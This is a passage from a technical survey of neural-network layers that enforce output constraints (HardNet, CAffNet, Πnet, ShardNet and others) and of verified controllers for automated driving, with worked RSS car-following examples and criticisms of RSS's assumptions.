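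An older design averages whole predictors instead of vertices. Mell, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Predictors for Enforcing Input-Output Specifications*, consider rules of the form "if the input is in region R, the output must be in the convex set B". Suppose the acceleration must not be positive when the gap is below 10 metres. One predictor G₀ is unrestricted, and another, G₁, can only produce values of zero or less. A proximity function ς(x) is 0 when the gap is below 10 metres and rises towards 1 as the gap grows. The output is

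F(x) = ς(x) G₀(x) + (1 − ς(x)) G₁(x).

Below 10 metres F equals G₁, so the rule holds, and beyond that the influence of G₁ fades gradually. Each combination of rules that can apply at once needs its own predictor, so c rules can require up to 2^c predictors.

Mell and colleagues tested the design on a simplified system that tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Two standard networks gave forbidden advice for 0.22% and 0.20% of inputs, while the safe predictors never did. Accuracy was about the same, at 96.7% against 96.9% on one dataset and 94.8% against 93.9% on the other.

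### Projection onto one constraint

Averaging reshapes every raw output. Projection leaves z alone if it is already allowed and otherwise moves it to the nearest allowed point. For a single constraint a·y ≤ b, there is a closed formula:

P(z) = z − a · max(0, a·z − b) / ‖a‖².

If z satisfies the constraint, the second term is zero. Otherwise, the formula moves z at right angles to the boundary, just far enough to reach it. Taking the dot product of both sides with a confirms that the result satisfies the constraint, because a·P(z) = a·z − max(0, a·z − b), which is the smaller of a·z and b.

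Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs and the constraint y₁ ≥ x·y₂, which depends on the input x. At x = 1, the constraint is −y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0, so a = (−1, 1) and b = 0. The raw output z = (3, 5) violates this constraint because a·z = 2, which is greater than b. Since ‖a‖² = 2, the projection is (3, 5) − (2/2)(−1, 1) = (4, 4). At x = 2, the same raw output would be projected to (4.4, 2.2) because the boundary is then y₁ = 2y₂.

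RAYEN, a method from 2023, pulls a forbidden output back along a straight line towards a fixed point inside the allowed set. This works for some curved convex sets as well as polytopes. But the allowed set cannot depend on the input, because each new set would need a new interior point and some computationally heavy preparation. RAYEN therefore cannot enforce a limit that depends on the gap to the car ahead.

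### Several constraints at once

With more than one constraint, the nearest allowed point has no simple formula in general. HardNet, Min and Azizan's method, gives up on the nearest point and settles for an allowed one. It takes constraints of the form bˡ(x) ≤ A(x) y ≤ bᵘ(x) and computes

P(z) = z + A⁺ [ max(0, bˡ − Az) − max(0, Az − bᵘ) ], where A⁺ = Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹.

Since A A⁺ is the identity matrix, multiplying P(z) by A gives A P(z) = Az + max(0, bˡ − Az) − max(0, Az − bᵘ). Each entry of A P(z) is therefore the corresponding entry of Az, clipped to its limits. HardNet thus clips the weighted sums in the constraint, while ordinary clipping acts on the outputs themselves.

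Suppose two waypoints have offsets w₁ and w₂ from the lane centre, where w₁ must lie between −0.8 and 0.8 metres and w₂ − w₁ must lie between −0.3 and 0.3 metres. HardNet changes the raw output (1.0, 0.9) to (0.8, 0.7) by reducing w₁ to 0.8 and keeping the difference at −0.1. The nearest allowed point is (0.8, 0.9), so HardNet moves the second waypoint unnecessarily.

The formula requires the rows of A to be linearly independent for every input, since otherwise AAᵀ has no inverse. A can therefore have no more rows than outputs, though each row can carry both an upper and a lower limit. Adding a limit on w₂ would make three rows for two outputs. The general pseudoinverse exists for every matrix, but with it the formula would turn (1.0, 0.9) into about (0.83, 0.77), and the first waypoint would still be outside its limit. Rows can be dependent even when there are fewer of them than outputs.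 The planner described earlier has sixteen outputs, and limits on its eight offsets and the seven differences between neighbours make only fifteen rows. But all fifteen involve the same eight offsets, so at most eight can be independent.

Min and Azizan tested HardNet on a simulated vehicle that had to steer around two elliptical obstacles. They defined safety with a barrier function h, which is non-negative only in safe states. The controller must never let h fall faster than a rate proportional to h, so h can approach zero but not cross it. For vehicles whose motion depends linearly on the control command, this requirement is a linear constraint on the command in each state.

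| Controller | Average cost of the trip | Largest violation | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network without constraints | 422 | 157.6 | 118.9 |
| Network with soft constraints | 480 | 6.9 | 4.0 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 0 |
| Simple controller with a safety filter | 948 | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee raised the cost by 8% compared with soft constraints. The soft-constrained vehicle appears to miss the obstacles in the trajectories that Min and Azizan plot, but the barrier constraint requires more than avoiding contact. The filter in the last row corrects the commands of a controller designed without regard to obstacles. It is just as safe as HardNet but has a much higher cost, because it keeps each command close to the original and cannot plan the whole trip.

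*CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes the condition on the rows. If the raw output breaks a constraint, the layer goes through every group of up to n constraints, where n is the number of outputs. For each group, it finds a point where those constraints hold with equality, then discards the point if it breaks any other constraint. The output is the remaining point nearest to z. If the allowed set isn't empty, at least one point remains, because every nonempty polyhedron has a smallest face (often a corner) where all the constraints hold, and one of these groups defines that face.

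With limits on both offsets and their difference, the raw output (1.0, 0.9) becomes (0.8, 0.8). Many points on a group's edge or face satisfy the equalities, so a second network learns which one to use. A small change in z can switch the selected group and make the output jump. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen with control commands.

The number of groups grows quickly. The fifteen two-sided limits on eight offsets make 30 inequalities, which form 8.7 million groups of up to eight. A reduced version that considers only single inequalities and groups of eight would still have 5.9 million. The method therefore suits a controller with two or three outputs better than a planner.

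In a test with three obstacles and limits on position and speed, a soft-constrained network violated 2.6% of the constraints, while CAffNet violated none. HardNet, used outside its assumptions, did no better than the soft constraints. CAffNet's average cost was about twice that of the other two. Zhao and colleagues also tried adding the layer only after training an ordinary network, but the robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal. The layer was equally safe in both cases, but the network learned a useful route only when trained with the layer.

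### Layers that repeat a correction

Some layers approach the allowed set in steps. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) looks for the point in a convex allowed set that is nearest to the network's raw output y. It adds a variable t = C y for the weighted sums that have limits, and splits the problem into two easier projections. The first is onto the set of pairs (y, t) that satisfy the equalities, including t = C y, and takes a matrix multiplication. The second is onto the set of pairs in which t is within its limits, and only requires clipping t. Πnet alternates between the two, using a standard scheme that converges to the nearest allowed point if the allowed set has some interior.

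In practice the layer stops after a fixed number of rounds and returns a point from the first set, so the equalities hold exactly (apart from rounding) but the inequalities hold only approximately. In a planned trajectory, the equalities can require each position to follow from the previous position and speed, while the inequalities limit acceleration. If the layer stopped early, the plan would be physically consistent but might brake slightly harder than allowed.

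An engineer can project onto stricter limits to compensate for the remaining error, but this guarantees that outputs stay within the original limits only if that error has a proven bound. Alternatively, the software can check whether each output y satisfies A y ≤ b, which takes one matrix multiplication, and switch to a fallback command if it doesn't.

DC3, a method from 2021, handles equality and inequality constraints separately. The network predicts some of the outputs, and the layer solves the equalities for the rest. The layer then takes gradient steps that reduce the inequality violations while keeping the equalities true. Convergence is proven only for linear constraints, and the result depends heavily on the size and number of the steps. Min and Azizan point out that solving the equalities can also fail. In the equality x·y₁ + (x − 1)·y₂ = 1, the layer cannot solve for y₁ when x =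 0 or for y₂ when x = 1, so neither choice works for all inputs.

Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet and DC3 on optimisation problems with up to 1,000 variables, 500 equalities and 500 inequalities. They accepted a solution if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was at most 5% above the optimum. Πnet met this standard for the vast majority of problems after 50 passes through the training data. On the large problems, DC3's violations were too big for practical use even after 1,000 passes. DC3 did not train on those problems with its default settings, so Grontas and colleagues had to adjust it first.

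HardNet++, published in 2026 by Min and Azizan with Andrea Goertzen and Kaveh Alim, extends HardNet to nonlinear constraints, such as staying outside an ellipse around an obstacle. It replaces the constraints with linear approximations at the current output, takes a step similar to HardNet's, and repeats. Using HardNet's exact step can stall, because that step only moves the output parallel to the boundaries of constraints that already hold. HardNet++ therefore replaces (AAᵀ)⁻¹ with (JJᵀ + εI)⁻¹, where J contains the slopes of the constraints and ε is a small positive number. Adding εI allows some movement towards or away from those boundaries and ensures that the inverse exists for any number of constraints.

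HardNet++ provably shrinks the violation by a constant factor at each step if the constraints are smooth enough, the gradients of the violated constraints never become nearly linearly dependent, and ε is large enough. These conditions are hard to check for a real vehicle. In the paper's test, a network planned ten steps for a small vehicle near an obstacle, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. The table gives results for 100 starting positions. HardNet++ made 500 corrections per plan.

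| | HardNet++ | DC3 | Soft constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost above the reference solver's | 1.4% | 13.6% | 24.8% |
| Largest error in the equations of motion | 0.058 | 0 | 0.209 |
| Largest violation of the control limits | 0.010 | 0.021 | 0.109 |
| Largest violation of the obstacle constraint | 0.006 | 0.066 | 0.045 |

HardNet++ produced the best plans and much smaller violations than soft constraints, but the violations were not zero, so its output still needs a margin and a check before it can support a safety argument.

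### Choosing between several allowed sets

When a car must pass a parked truck on either the left or the right, the allowed set has two separate pieces. The average of a point on the left and a point on the right may be inside the truck, so a layer that outputs a weighted average of allowed points can't guarantee an allowed output. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) handles a union of polytopes by selecting one and projecting onto it.

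A second network, the classifier, estimates the distance from the raw output to each polytope. The layer then overrides some of these estimates so that a polytope containing the raw output scores 0, an empty one scores 1, and all others score strictly between 0 and 1. The layer selects the polytope with the lowest score and uses an optimiser to find the nearest point in it. As long as at least one polytope is not empty, the layer never selects an empty one, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy. An inaccurate classifier might make the car take a longer path around the truck than necessary, but it can't make the car hit the truck if the polytopes are correct.

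Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on a task from their earlier work on exact output sets, in which a controller with three hidden units must keep a moving object's position and speed inside a non-convex set. Ordinary training produced a controller that matched the desired control with an error of 0.000008 but often let the object's state leave the set. Their earlier method repaired the violations but raised the error to 0.8. ShardNet met the constraint before training began and reached an error of 0.3. The comparison covers one system with two state variables.

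### How the methods compare

| Method | Constraints | May depend on the input | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | A range for each output | Yes | Exact | Lower limit not above upper limit |
| Sigmoid scaling | A range for each output | Yes | Exact, but limits only approached | Lower limit below upper limit |
| ConstraintNet | A polytope | Yes | Exact, but boundary only approached | Vertices known |
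| Safe predictors | A convex set for each input region | Yes | Exact | One predictor for each combination of rules |
| RAYEN | Linear and some curved convex constraints | No | Exact | A known point inside the set |
| HardNet | Linear, two-sided | Yes | Exact | Independent rows, set not empty |
| CAffNet | Any number of linear constraints | Yes | Exact | Set not empty |
| ShardNet | A union of polytopes | Yes | Exact | At least one polytope not empty |
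| Πnet | Convex | Yes | Equalities exact, inequalities in the limit | Set has some interior |
| DC3 | Linear and nonlinear | Yes | In the limit, for linear constraints | Equalities solvable for the chosen outputs |
| HardNet++ | Linear and nonlinear | Yes | In the limit | Smoothness and slope conditions |

"Exact" refers to real-number arithmetic. Rounding can push a result slightly over a limit in every method except clipping, and an optimiser such as the one in ShardNet stops once it is within a small tolerance. For a single acceleration command, clipping or sigmoid scaling is enough, even if several rules each set an upper limit, because the software can apply the lowest one. The more complicated layers are useful when constraints link several outputs.

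### Whether the layer weakens the network

Restricting the output could also restrict what the network can learn. With enough units, an ordinary network can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a bounded region (the universal approximation theorem). Min and Azizan prove that HardNet keeps this ability for every function that satisfies the constraints.

Their proof compares errors before and after the layer. Let f* be a target function that satisfies the constraints, and let f be an ordinary network. Then at every input

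‖f* − P(f)‖ ≤ (1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖) · ‖f* − f‖.

If A varies continuously over a closed and bounded input region, the factor in brackets has a maximum K. The layer's output is then within 0.01 of the target whenever the ordinary network's output is within 0.01/K of the target. In the example with two waypoints, K is about 6.2. For projection to the nearest point of a convex set, the factor is 1, because the projection never increases the distance to a target inside the set. Zhao and colleagues prove a similar theorem for CAffNet.

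These theorems guarantee only that suitable weights exist. They don't give the number of units the network needs or guarantee that gradient descent will find the weights. When the rows of A are almost linearly dependent, K can be very large, and the ordinary network must be far more accurate. A network trained on poor data can also approximate the wrong function very well, so it may drive badly while staying within its limits.

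Min and Azizan measured the effect on accuracy with a function of one variable and four constraints, each covering part of the range from −2 to 2. When the training data covered the whole range, the squared error was 0.06 with HardNet and 0.05 with soft constraints, so the guarantee barely reduced accuracy. When the data covered only −1.2 to 1.2, HardNet's error was 0.16 and that of the soft-constrained network was 2.36. HardNet did better because it alone enforced the constraints where there was no data, and they narrowed down the correct output there. Constraints that barely narrow down the correct output would not bring such a gain.

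### Vanishing gradients

HardNet can have zero gradients, as clipping does. If there are as many constraint rows as outputs and the raw output z violates all of them, small changes in z don't affect the result. For a single acceleration command, HardNet is the same as clipping, so this happens whenever z is outside the band. Suppose z is 5, the upper limit is 2 and the correct acceleration is 1. The output is 2, which is too high, but the gradient is zero, so training on this example doesn't lower z. With more outputs than rows, the gradient is zero only if the remaining error lies entirely in directions that the violated constraints block.

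In a small demonstration by Min and Azizan, training on one example got stuck in this way. Adding a second example solved the problem, because changing the weights for one input also changes the output for the other. Increasing the learning rate tenfold also worked. Min and Azizan argue that the problem is rare when each training step uses many examples. As a precaution, a developer can first train without the layer, using a penalty to bring the raw outputs into the allowed set, and then switch the layer on.

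### When no output is allowed

Every guarantee in the table assumes that at least one output is allowed. Suppose another car cuts in so closely that the autonomous car must brake at 6 m/s² or more to avoid a collision, but its brakes can manage only 4 m/s². The upper limit on acceleration is then −6 and the lower limit is −4, so no acceleration satisfies both.

When the upper limit on acceleration (−6 m/s²) is below the lower limit (−4 m/s²), no value is allowed, but many layers still return one without warning. Clipping gives −6 or −4, depending on whether the code applies the upper or the lower limit last. Sigmoid scaling gives a value between −6 and −4, which breaks both limits. HardNet's formula turns a raw command to accelerate at 1 m/s² into −6 and a raw command to brake at 8 m/s² into −4, so the harder braking request produces gentler braking. CAffNet has nothing to return because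 no candidate point passes its test. ShardNet detects the conflict because every polytope has a score of 1, and Chung and Kousik recommend a backup controller for such cases.

Software can check whether the limits conflict before using them and apply full braking if they do. It is better to choose limits that prevent conflicts, so that every allowed command leads to a state that also has an allowed command. Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet with limits derived from learned functions meant to have this property. All simulated runs stayed safe with the two functions that had passed formal verification. With an unverified function, about 0.17% of 3,000 runs reached a state with no allowed command and about 0.67% broke a safety constraint, even though each run lasted only ten steps.

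### Limits computed from wrong data

A faulty sensor reading can make a limit too loose, as in the earlier example of an overstated gap. It can also make a limit too strict, so that a constraint layer blocks a safe command. Suppose the software restricts braking to 2 m/s² because the rear radar falsely reports a car close behind. A pedestrian steps out, and the network, which receives the camera images, outputs a command to brake at 4 m/s². The layer reduces this to 2 m/s², whereas a soft constraint would have let the correct command reach the brakes.

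The usual precaution is to compute each limit from the worst case within the sensor's error. If the radar measures a gap of 30 metres with an error of at most 2 metres, the software uses 28 metres to limit acceleration. This shrinks the allowed set, so the car drives more cautiously and the limits are more likely to conflict. The precaution also requires a reliable bound on the sensor's error, and no such bound exists when the radar misses the car ahead altogether. Zhao and colleagues similarly warn that their own method's guarantee does not cover hazards missing from the constraints or errors in the vehicle model.

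## A car-following controller with guaranteed acceleration limits

A constraint layer can keep a command inside given limits, but someone has to determine which limits prevent a crash. Brosowsky did this for a car-following controller, the part of adaptive cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Every 0.1 seconds, a neural network receives the gap and both cars' speeds and accelerations, and returns an acceleration command. The limits on that command come from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of careful driving. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*.

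### The safe distance

RSS makes the rear car responsible for staying far enough back to stop in a defined worst case. In that case, the lead car suddenly brakes at a rate B until it stops. The rear car needs a response time ρ before it reacts, and accelerates at a rate a during that time. It then brakes at a rate b until it stops. If v is the rear car's speed and w the lead car's, their stopping distances are

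rear: vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b), lead: w²/(2B).

The safe distance is the rear car's stopping distance minus the lead car's, or zero if the difference is negative. Brosowsky uses ρ = 0.5 s, a = 3 m/s², b = 7 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². With both cars at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the rear car covers 15.375 m before it brakes and 70.875 m while braking, a total of 86.25 m. The lead car needs 56.25 m to stop, so the safe distance is 30 m.

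Comparing the stopping distances is enough because the lead car brakes harder than the rear car. Once their speeds are equal, the lead car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. If the lead car brakes more gently than 8 m/s², it is further ahead at every moment, so the worst case covers that too.

### From a distance to a limit on acceleration

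Under plain RSS, the rear car may accelerate freely until the gap reaches the safe distance, and then it must brake fully. To avoid this jolt, Brosowsky replaces the switch with an upper limit on acceleration that decreases as the gap closes.

The new limit comes from a gentler version of the rear car's manoeuvre. After the response time, the car's acceleration falls from c by 6 m/s² every second until it reaches −7 m/s², and stays there until the car stops. The upper limit is the value of c at which the rear car would stop just short of the lead car. A higher c always lengthens the stopping distance, so there is exactly one such value, and a standard numerical solver can find it.

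If c = 2 m/s² and both cars are at 30 m/s, the following car covers 15.4 m during the response, 46.1 m while its acceleration changes from +2 to −7 m/s², and 55.0 m during the remaining braking. The total of 116.5 m is about 60 m more than the lead car's stopping distance, so 2 m/s² is the upper limit at a gap of 60 m. The controller also aims for this gap at 30 m/s, because its target is the distance the car travels in two seconds.

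The lower limit comes from ISO 15622, a standard for adaptive cruise control. It is −3.5 m/s² above 20 m/s and loosens to −5 m/s² at low speed. At 30 m/s the two limits are as follows.

| Gap | Upper limit (m/s²) | Lower limit (m/s²) | Commands left to the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 m or more | 3.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 to 3.0 |
| 60 m | 2.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 to 2.0 |
| 48 m | 0 | −3.5 | −3.5 to 0 |
| 40 m | −1.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 to −1.8 |
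| 34.5 m | −3.5 | −3.5 | −3.5 only |
| 32 m | −4.7 | Replaced by −4.7 | −4.7 only |
| 30 m or less | −7.0 | Replaced by −7.0 | −7.0 only |

Below 34.5 m, the upper limit falls below the lower limit. Brosowsky then lowers the lower limit to match the upper one, so the car brakes at exactly that rate and the network has no influence. Lowering the limit is possible because the original value of −3.5 m/s² is a rule for cruise control, and the brakes can slow the car faster.

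### Blending the two limits

One version of the controller uses ConstraintNet's weighted average, with the lower limit l and the upper limit u as the two corners. If the earlier layers produce the numbers z₁ and z₂, the command is

y = (1 − p)·l + p·u, where p = e^(z₂)/(e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)).

(The thesis prints the lower limit in both terms. This is a misprint, because its text describes an average of the two limits, as does the general formula that Brosowsky and colleagues published earlier.)

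Suppose the network outputs z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1, so p = 0.73. At a gap of 40 m, the command is 0.27 × (−3.5) + 0.73 × (−1.8) = −2.3 m/s². At 60 m, the same outputs give +0.5 m/s². In the emergency range, l and u are equal, so the braking is the same for any z₁ and z₂.

### Training and results

Brosowsky trained the controller by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The reward was highest when the time gap, roughly the distance to the lead car divided by the car's own speed, was between 1.9 and 2.1 seconds. A comfort term subtracted points for strong acceleration commands and for jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The lead car sometimes drove steadily and sometimes in stop-and-go traffic. About every two minutes, a car cut in or the lead car left the lane.

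The experiment compared four versions of the controller, all of which received the acceleration limits as inputs. The first did not enforce them. The second used the same kind of network, but separate code clipped its commands to the limits. The third, labelled "projection", clipped the commands inside the network, so the clipping affected the gradients during training. The fourth was ConstraintNet. The last three stayed within the limits during training as well.

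Each training run lasted a million steps, or almost 28 hours of simulated driving. Brosowsky trained six agents per version from different random starting weights and tested each agent in 100 episodes of up to five minutes. The table gives means and standard deviations over the six agents.

| Version | Time-gap error (s) | Mean acceleration or braking (m/s²) | Mean jerk (m/s³) | Episodes with a crash |
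|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1.29 ± 0.49 | 0.32 ± 0.05 | 0.07 ± 0.01 | 7 ± 11% |
| Clipping | 0.52 ± 0.20 | 0.35 ± 0.02 | 0.09 ± 0.01 | 0 |
| Projection | 0.82 ± 0.49 | 0.33 ± 0.02 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0 |
| ConstraintNet | 0.52 ± 0.16 | 0.35 ± 0.01 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0 |

The limits removed the crashes and, with clipping and ConstraintNet, more than halved the time-gap error. Projection's error looks larger, but with six agents and such a wide spread the difference may be due to chance. ConstraintNet learned fastest and most steadily, followed by projection, clipping and the version without limits. Brosowsky suggests the gradients explain this order. ConstraintNet's gradient varies smoothly, while projection has a zero gradient outside the limits. With separate clipping, the gradient carries no information about the limits.

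The crash rate of the agents without limits fell from over 60% to about 10% during training. Brosowsky then trained agents without the comfort term, so that the reward depended only on the time gap. Their crash rate quickly fell almost to zero, but they still crashed occasionally. ConstraintNet also kept its distance more accurately without the comfort term, with an error of 0.26 seconds, but its mean jerk was nine times as high.

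If the 600 episodes are treated as a random sample, the absence of crashes shows only that crashes probably occur in fewer than 0.5% of episodes. The proof is a stronger reason to expect no crashes, and it doesn't depend on how well the network drives. When Brosowsky cut the network from 256 to 64 neurons per layer, the agents still never crashed, even though their time-gap error rose to 2.16 seconds, more than the gap they were meant to keep.

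### From one command to a whole journey

The layer guarantees that each acceleration command is within its limits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use induction over time to show that the car never hits the one ahead.

Suppose the car starts with more than the safe distance to the lead car. It cannot collide while the gap stays above that distance. If the gap shrinks to the safe distance, the car has just enough room for the worst-case manoeuvre, and from then on the upper acceleration limit requires full braking. Either the gap becomes safe again, or the car stops without touching the lead car and waits until it is safe to move. The same argument then applies again, so the car never hits the lead car. Brosowsky's limit is at least as strict as the RSS rule at every gap, so the same proof applies.

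The argument extends to several cars ahead. Each car sets its own upper limit on acceleration, and a command below the lowest limit satisfies them all. This works because RSS never requires a lead car to speed up when another car approaches from behind. If it did, a car in the middle might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked version of the proof for motion along the lane. It uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine control decisions with continuous motion.

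The proof also assumes that the car carries out its commands in time. In Brosowsky's simulator, braking builds up gradually. If a car is accelerating at 3 m/s² when the command changes to −7 m/s², half a second later it is braking at only 5.1 m/s², not the 7 m/s² that RSS assumes. The safe distance is still long enough, because RSS also assumes that the car accelerates throughout that half second. The formula allows 86.25 m for stopping from 30 m/s, and the simulated car would need about 77 m, or 81 m if the command came one control step late.

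### A verified car in a crosswind

A guarantee for one network with fixed weights can support the same kind of induction. In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues present a tool that connects neural network verifiers to programs for writing and checking proofs. Their example is a car driving in a crosswind on a straight road 6 units wide. The wind speed changes by at most 1 unit per time step, and the sensor that measures the car's sideways position is wrong by at most 0.25. A small network computes u, a change in the car's sideways velocity, from the current sensor reading s and the previous reading r.

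The network must satisfy one condition. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 of the road's centre,

−1.25 < u + 2s − r < 1.25.

This is a linear output constraint whose two limits vary with the input. Vehicle turns it into two queries, one for each limit, and passes them to the verifier Marabou.

The induction assumes that the car's next position would be less than 2 from the centre if the wind stayed the same. A change in the wind can shift the car by at most 1 more, so the condition keeps it less than 3 from the centre, which is still on the road.

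The proof must then show that the new q is also less than 2 from the centre. Let p be the old position and p′ the new one. With no further change in wind or velocity, the car would move by p′ − p again. The network adds u, so the new q is 2p′ − p + u. The network's condition keeps the same expression, calculated from readings, less than 1.25 from the centre. Using true positions instead changes the result by at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75. The new q is therefore less than 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 from the centre, and the argument can repeat for the next step.

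A more accurate sensor loosens the bound the network has to meet. If the sensor could be wrong by 0.5, the errors would use up 1.5 of the 2 units, and the network would have to keep u + 2s − r within 0.5 of zero.

Daggitt and colleagues checked the induction in Agda, a proof-checking program. Agda doesn't recheck Marabou's result, but Vehicle stores a digital fingerprint of the network file, and the proof fails if the file changes. They call their example a toy scenario because a real controller would also have to reach destinations and avoid obstacles.

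### What the car-following guarantee assumes

Brosowsky's simulator generated only situations that the proof covers. Every episode began with more than the safe distance between the cars, and every car that cut in left at least the safe distance. Real drivers sometimes cut in closer, and the next chapter of Brosowsky's thesis is about predicting cut-ins early.

Suppose a car cuts in 10 m ahead, with both cars at 30 m/s. The upper limit immediately drops to −7 m/s². The rear car has to slow by about 4 m/s before 10 m is a safe distance again, which takes roughly a second. If the new lead car brakes hard during that second, the cars may collide even though the controller stays within its limits. The tests included no such cases, so the zero crash rate doesn't apply to them.

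The simulator also gave the controller exact measurements. If a radar reported the lead car's speed as 31 m/s instead of 30, the computed safe distance would fall from 30 m to 26 m.

The proof also assumes that the lead car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, note that most vehicles are not designed to brake harder than 1 g, or 9.8 m/s², but that some on public roads probably can. If the lead car brakes at 1 g, the safe distance in the example rises from 30 m to about 40 m. The target gap of 60 m would be enough, but the acceleration limits don't force the network to keep it.

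The rear car's braking ability matters even more. If a wet road reduced it from 7 to 4 m/s² while the lead car could still brake at 8 m/s², the safe distance would be 83 m. Koopman and colleagues calculate distances for two cars at 25 m/s, with slightly different assumptions. When the lead car can brake at up to 1 g, the rear car needs 40.5 m if it can brake at 0.6 g, but 695 m if ice reduces its braking to 0.05 g.

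### Criticisms of RSS and its current use

Koopman and colleagues also found that the RSS formula can give too short a distance. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, but the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the lead car at only 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe distance of zero because the rear car needs less distance to stop. But if the lead car starts braking half a second earlier, the gap shrinks by 1 m before the rear car slows to the lead car's speed. Cars driving bumper to bumper would collide, even though their computed stopping points are far apart. The gap would shrink by more than 1 m if the rear car accelerated before braking instead of holding its speed. Koopman and colleagues add a term for such cases. Brosowsky's controller doesn't need it because it assumes that the lead car has the stronger brakes.

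Other hazards violate the formula's assumptions. The lead car may hit a boulder and stop faster than any brakes could stop it, swerve to reveal a stationary car, or slide backwards down an icy hill. Allowing for all of this at all times would make the car drive too cautiously to be useful. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many small classes, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice, each with its own limits and proof. The remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right class. Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time, funded this work and employed one of its three authors.

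Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They write that no car can rule out every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that a car never causes an accident. One of its rules forbids reckless cut-ins, so in the 10 m example the driver who cut in would be to blame.

They also acknowledge that the proof fails if the lead car brakes harder than assumed. Assuming a higher braking rate makes the model safer but less usable. If the lead car's braking had no upper limit, the rear car would have to treat it as a stationary obstacle and would need a gap of 86.25 m at 30 m/s. They want regulators to choose the values, because these determine what drivers may assume about each other. In *Vision Zero* (2018), the same three researchers address the worry about slow traffic with a system that brakes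 early, and only when a dangerous situation is developing.

Other objections concern RSS's definitions. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) models delays explicitly and finds that two cars can then differ on when a situation became dangerous. RSS uses that moment to assign blame. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS gives equations for its physics but doesn't state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive the rules' consequences. It supplies a version in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. Both objections matter more for deciding who is responsible for an accident than for the car-following proof, which concerns only whether the rear car can stop.

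RSS is no longer only theoretical, though evidence of its use on roads is limited. Koopman and colleagues reported in 2019 that Mobileye was using it in its fleet of automated test vehicles. In a post that year titled *Innovation Requires Originality*, Mobileye accused the chip maker Nvidia of copying RSS in a rival model called Safety Force Field. A standards project at the engineering association IEEE, P2846, addresses formal safety models for automated driving decisions, and *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) cites it alongside RSS.

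Researchers still build on the RSS model. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous test scenarios, calls the RSS distances intentionally conservative. Conservative distances suit a car on the road, but difficult test scenarios must be dangerous and still physically avoidable, so it replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones set by physical limits.

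## What can be proved about networks that steer from camera images

The car-following and crosswind proofs cover ranges of a few numbers, such as a gap and two speeds. A network that steers from a camera receives thousands of pixel values, so a proof about it has to cover a set of images. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), a paper on networks that locate points in images, notes that few studies handle camera images directly. In those studies, researchers spend much of their effort finding sets of images that a verifier can process and that still resemble what a camera sees.

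### Why a set of images is hard to write down

There is no clear and complete mathematical description of all images with a car 5 metres ahead, because they differ in the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road. This example comes from *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024).

The usual substitute is a ball around one image, in which each pixel may change by up to ε. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the road is at 0.3 and a lane marking at 0.7, and fog raises these values to 0.55 and 0.75. To include the foggy image, ε must be at least 0.25. The ball then also includes an image in which the road and the marking are both 0.5, so the marking is invisible. In others, some road pixels rise to 0.55 while their neighbours fall to 0.05, which can create a false line with more contrast than the real one. No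 network could steer correctly on all of these images. With ε = 0.1, the marking is visible in every image, but the ball no longer includes the foggy one.

### The Audi waypoint network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried to learn the description of the relevant images instead. They studied a network from Audi that takes camera images and outputs the next waypoint and the car's orientation, as a backup to a conventional perception system. One aim was to prove that the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right.

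The limit on steering is a linear constraint on the network's output. A small classifier describes the bend, using the values of neurons near the end of the Audi network instead of the pixels. It was trained on images labelled as showing a right bend or not. The verifier then searches only the last few layers for neuron values that the classifier labels as a right bend and that make the network steer far left. If no such values exist, no image can produce them, whatever the earlier layers do.

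Without limits on the neuron values, the search would include combinations that no road image produces. Cheng and colleagues therefore recorded each neuron's lowest and highest values on training images from a stretch of the German A9 motorway. Where these ranges were too loose, they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons' values. The proof assumes that the values stay within the recorded limits, and a monitor in the car has to raise a warning when they don't.

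The method proved that the network never suggests steering far left in a right bend. It couldn't prove that the network never suggests going straight there, and Cheng and colleagues suspect a weakness in the network itself. The classifier did little better than chance on some other descriptions, such as traffic in the next lane. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because the network discards information irrelevant to the waypoint before its last layers.

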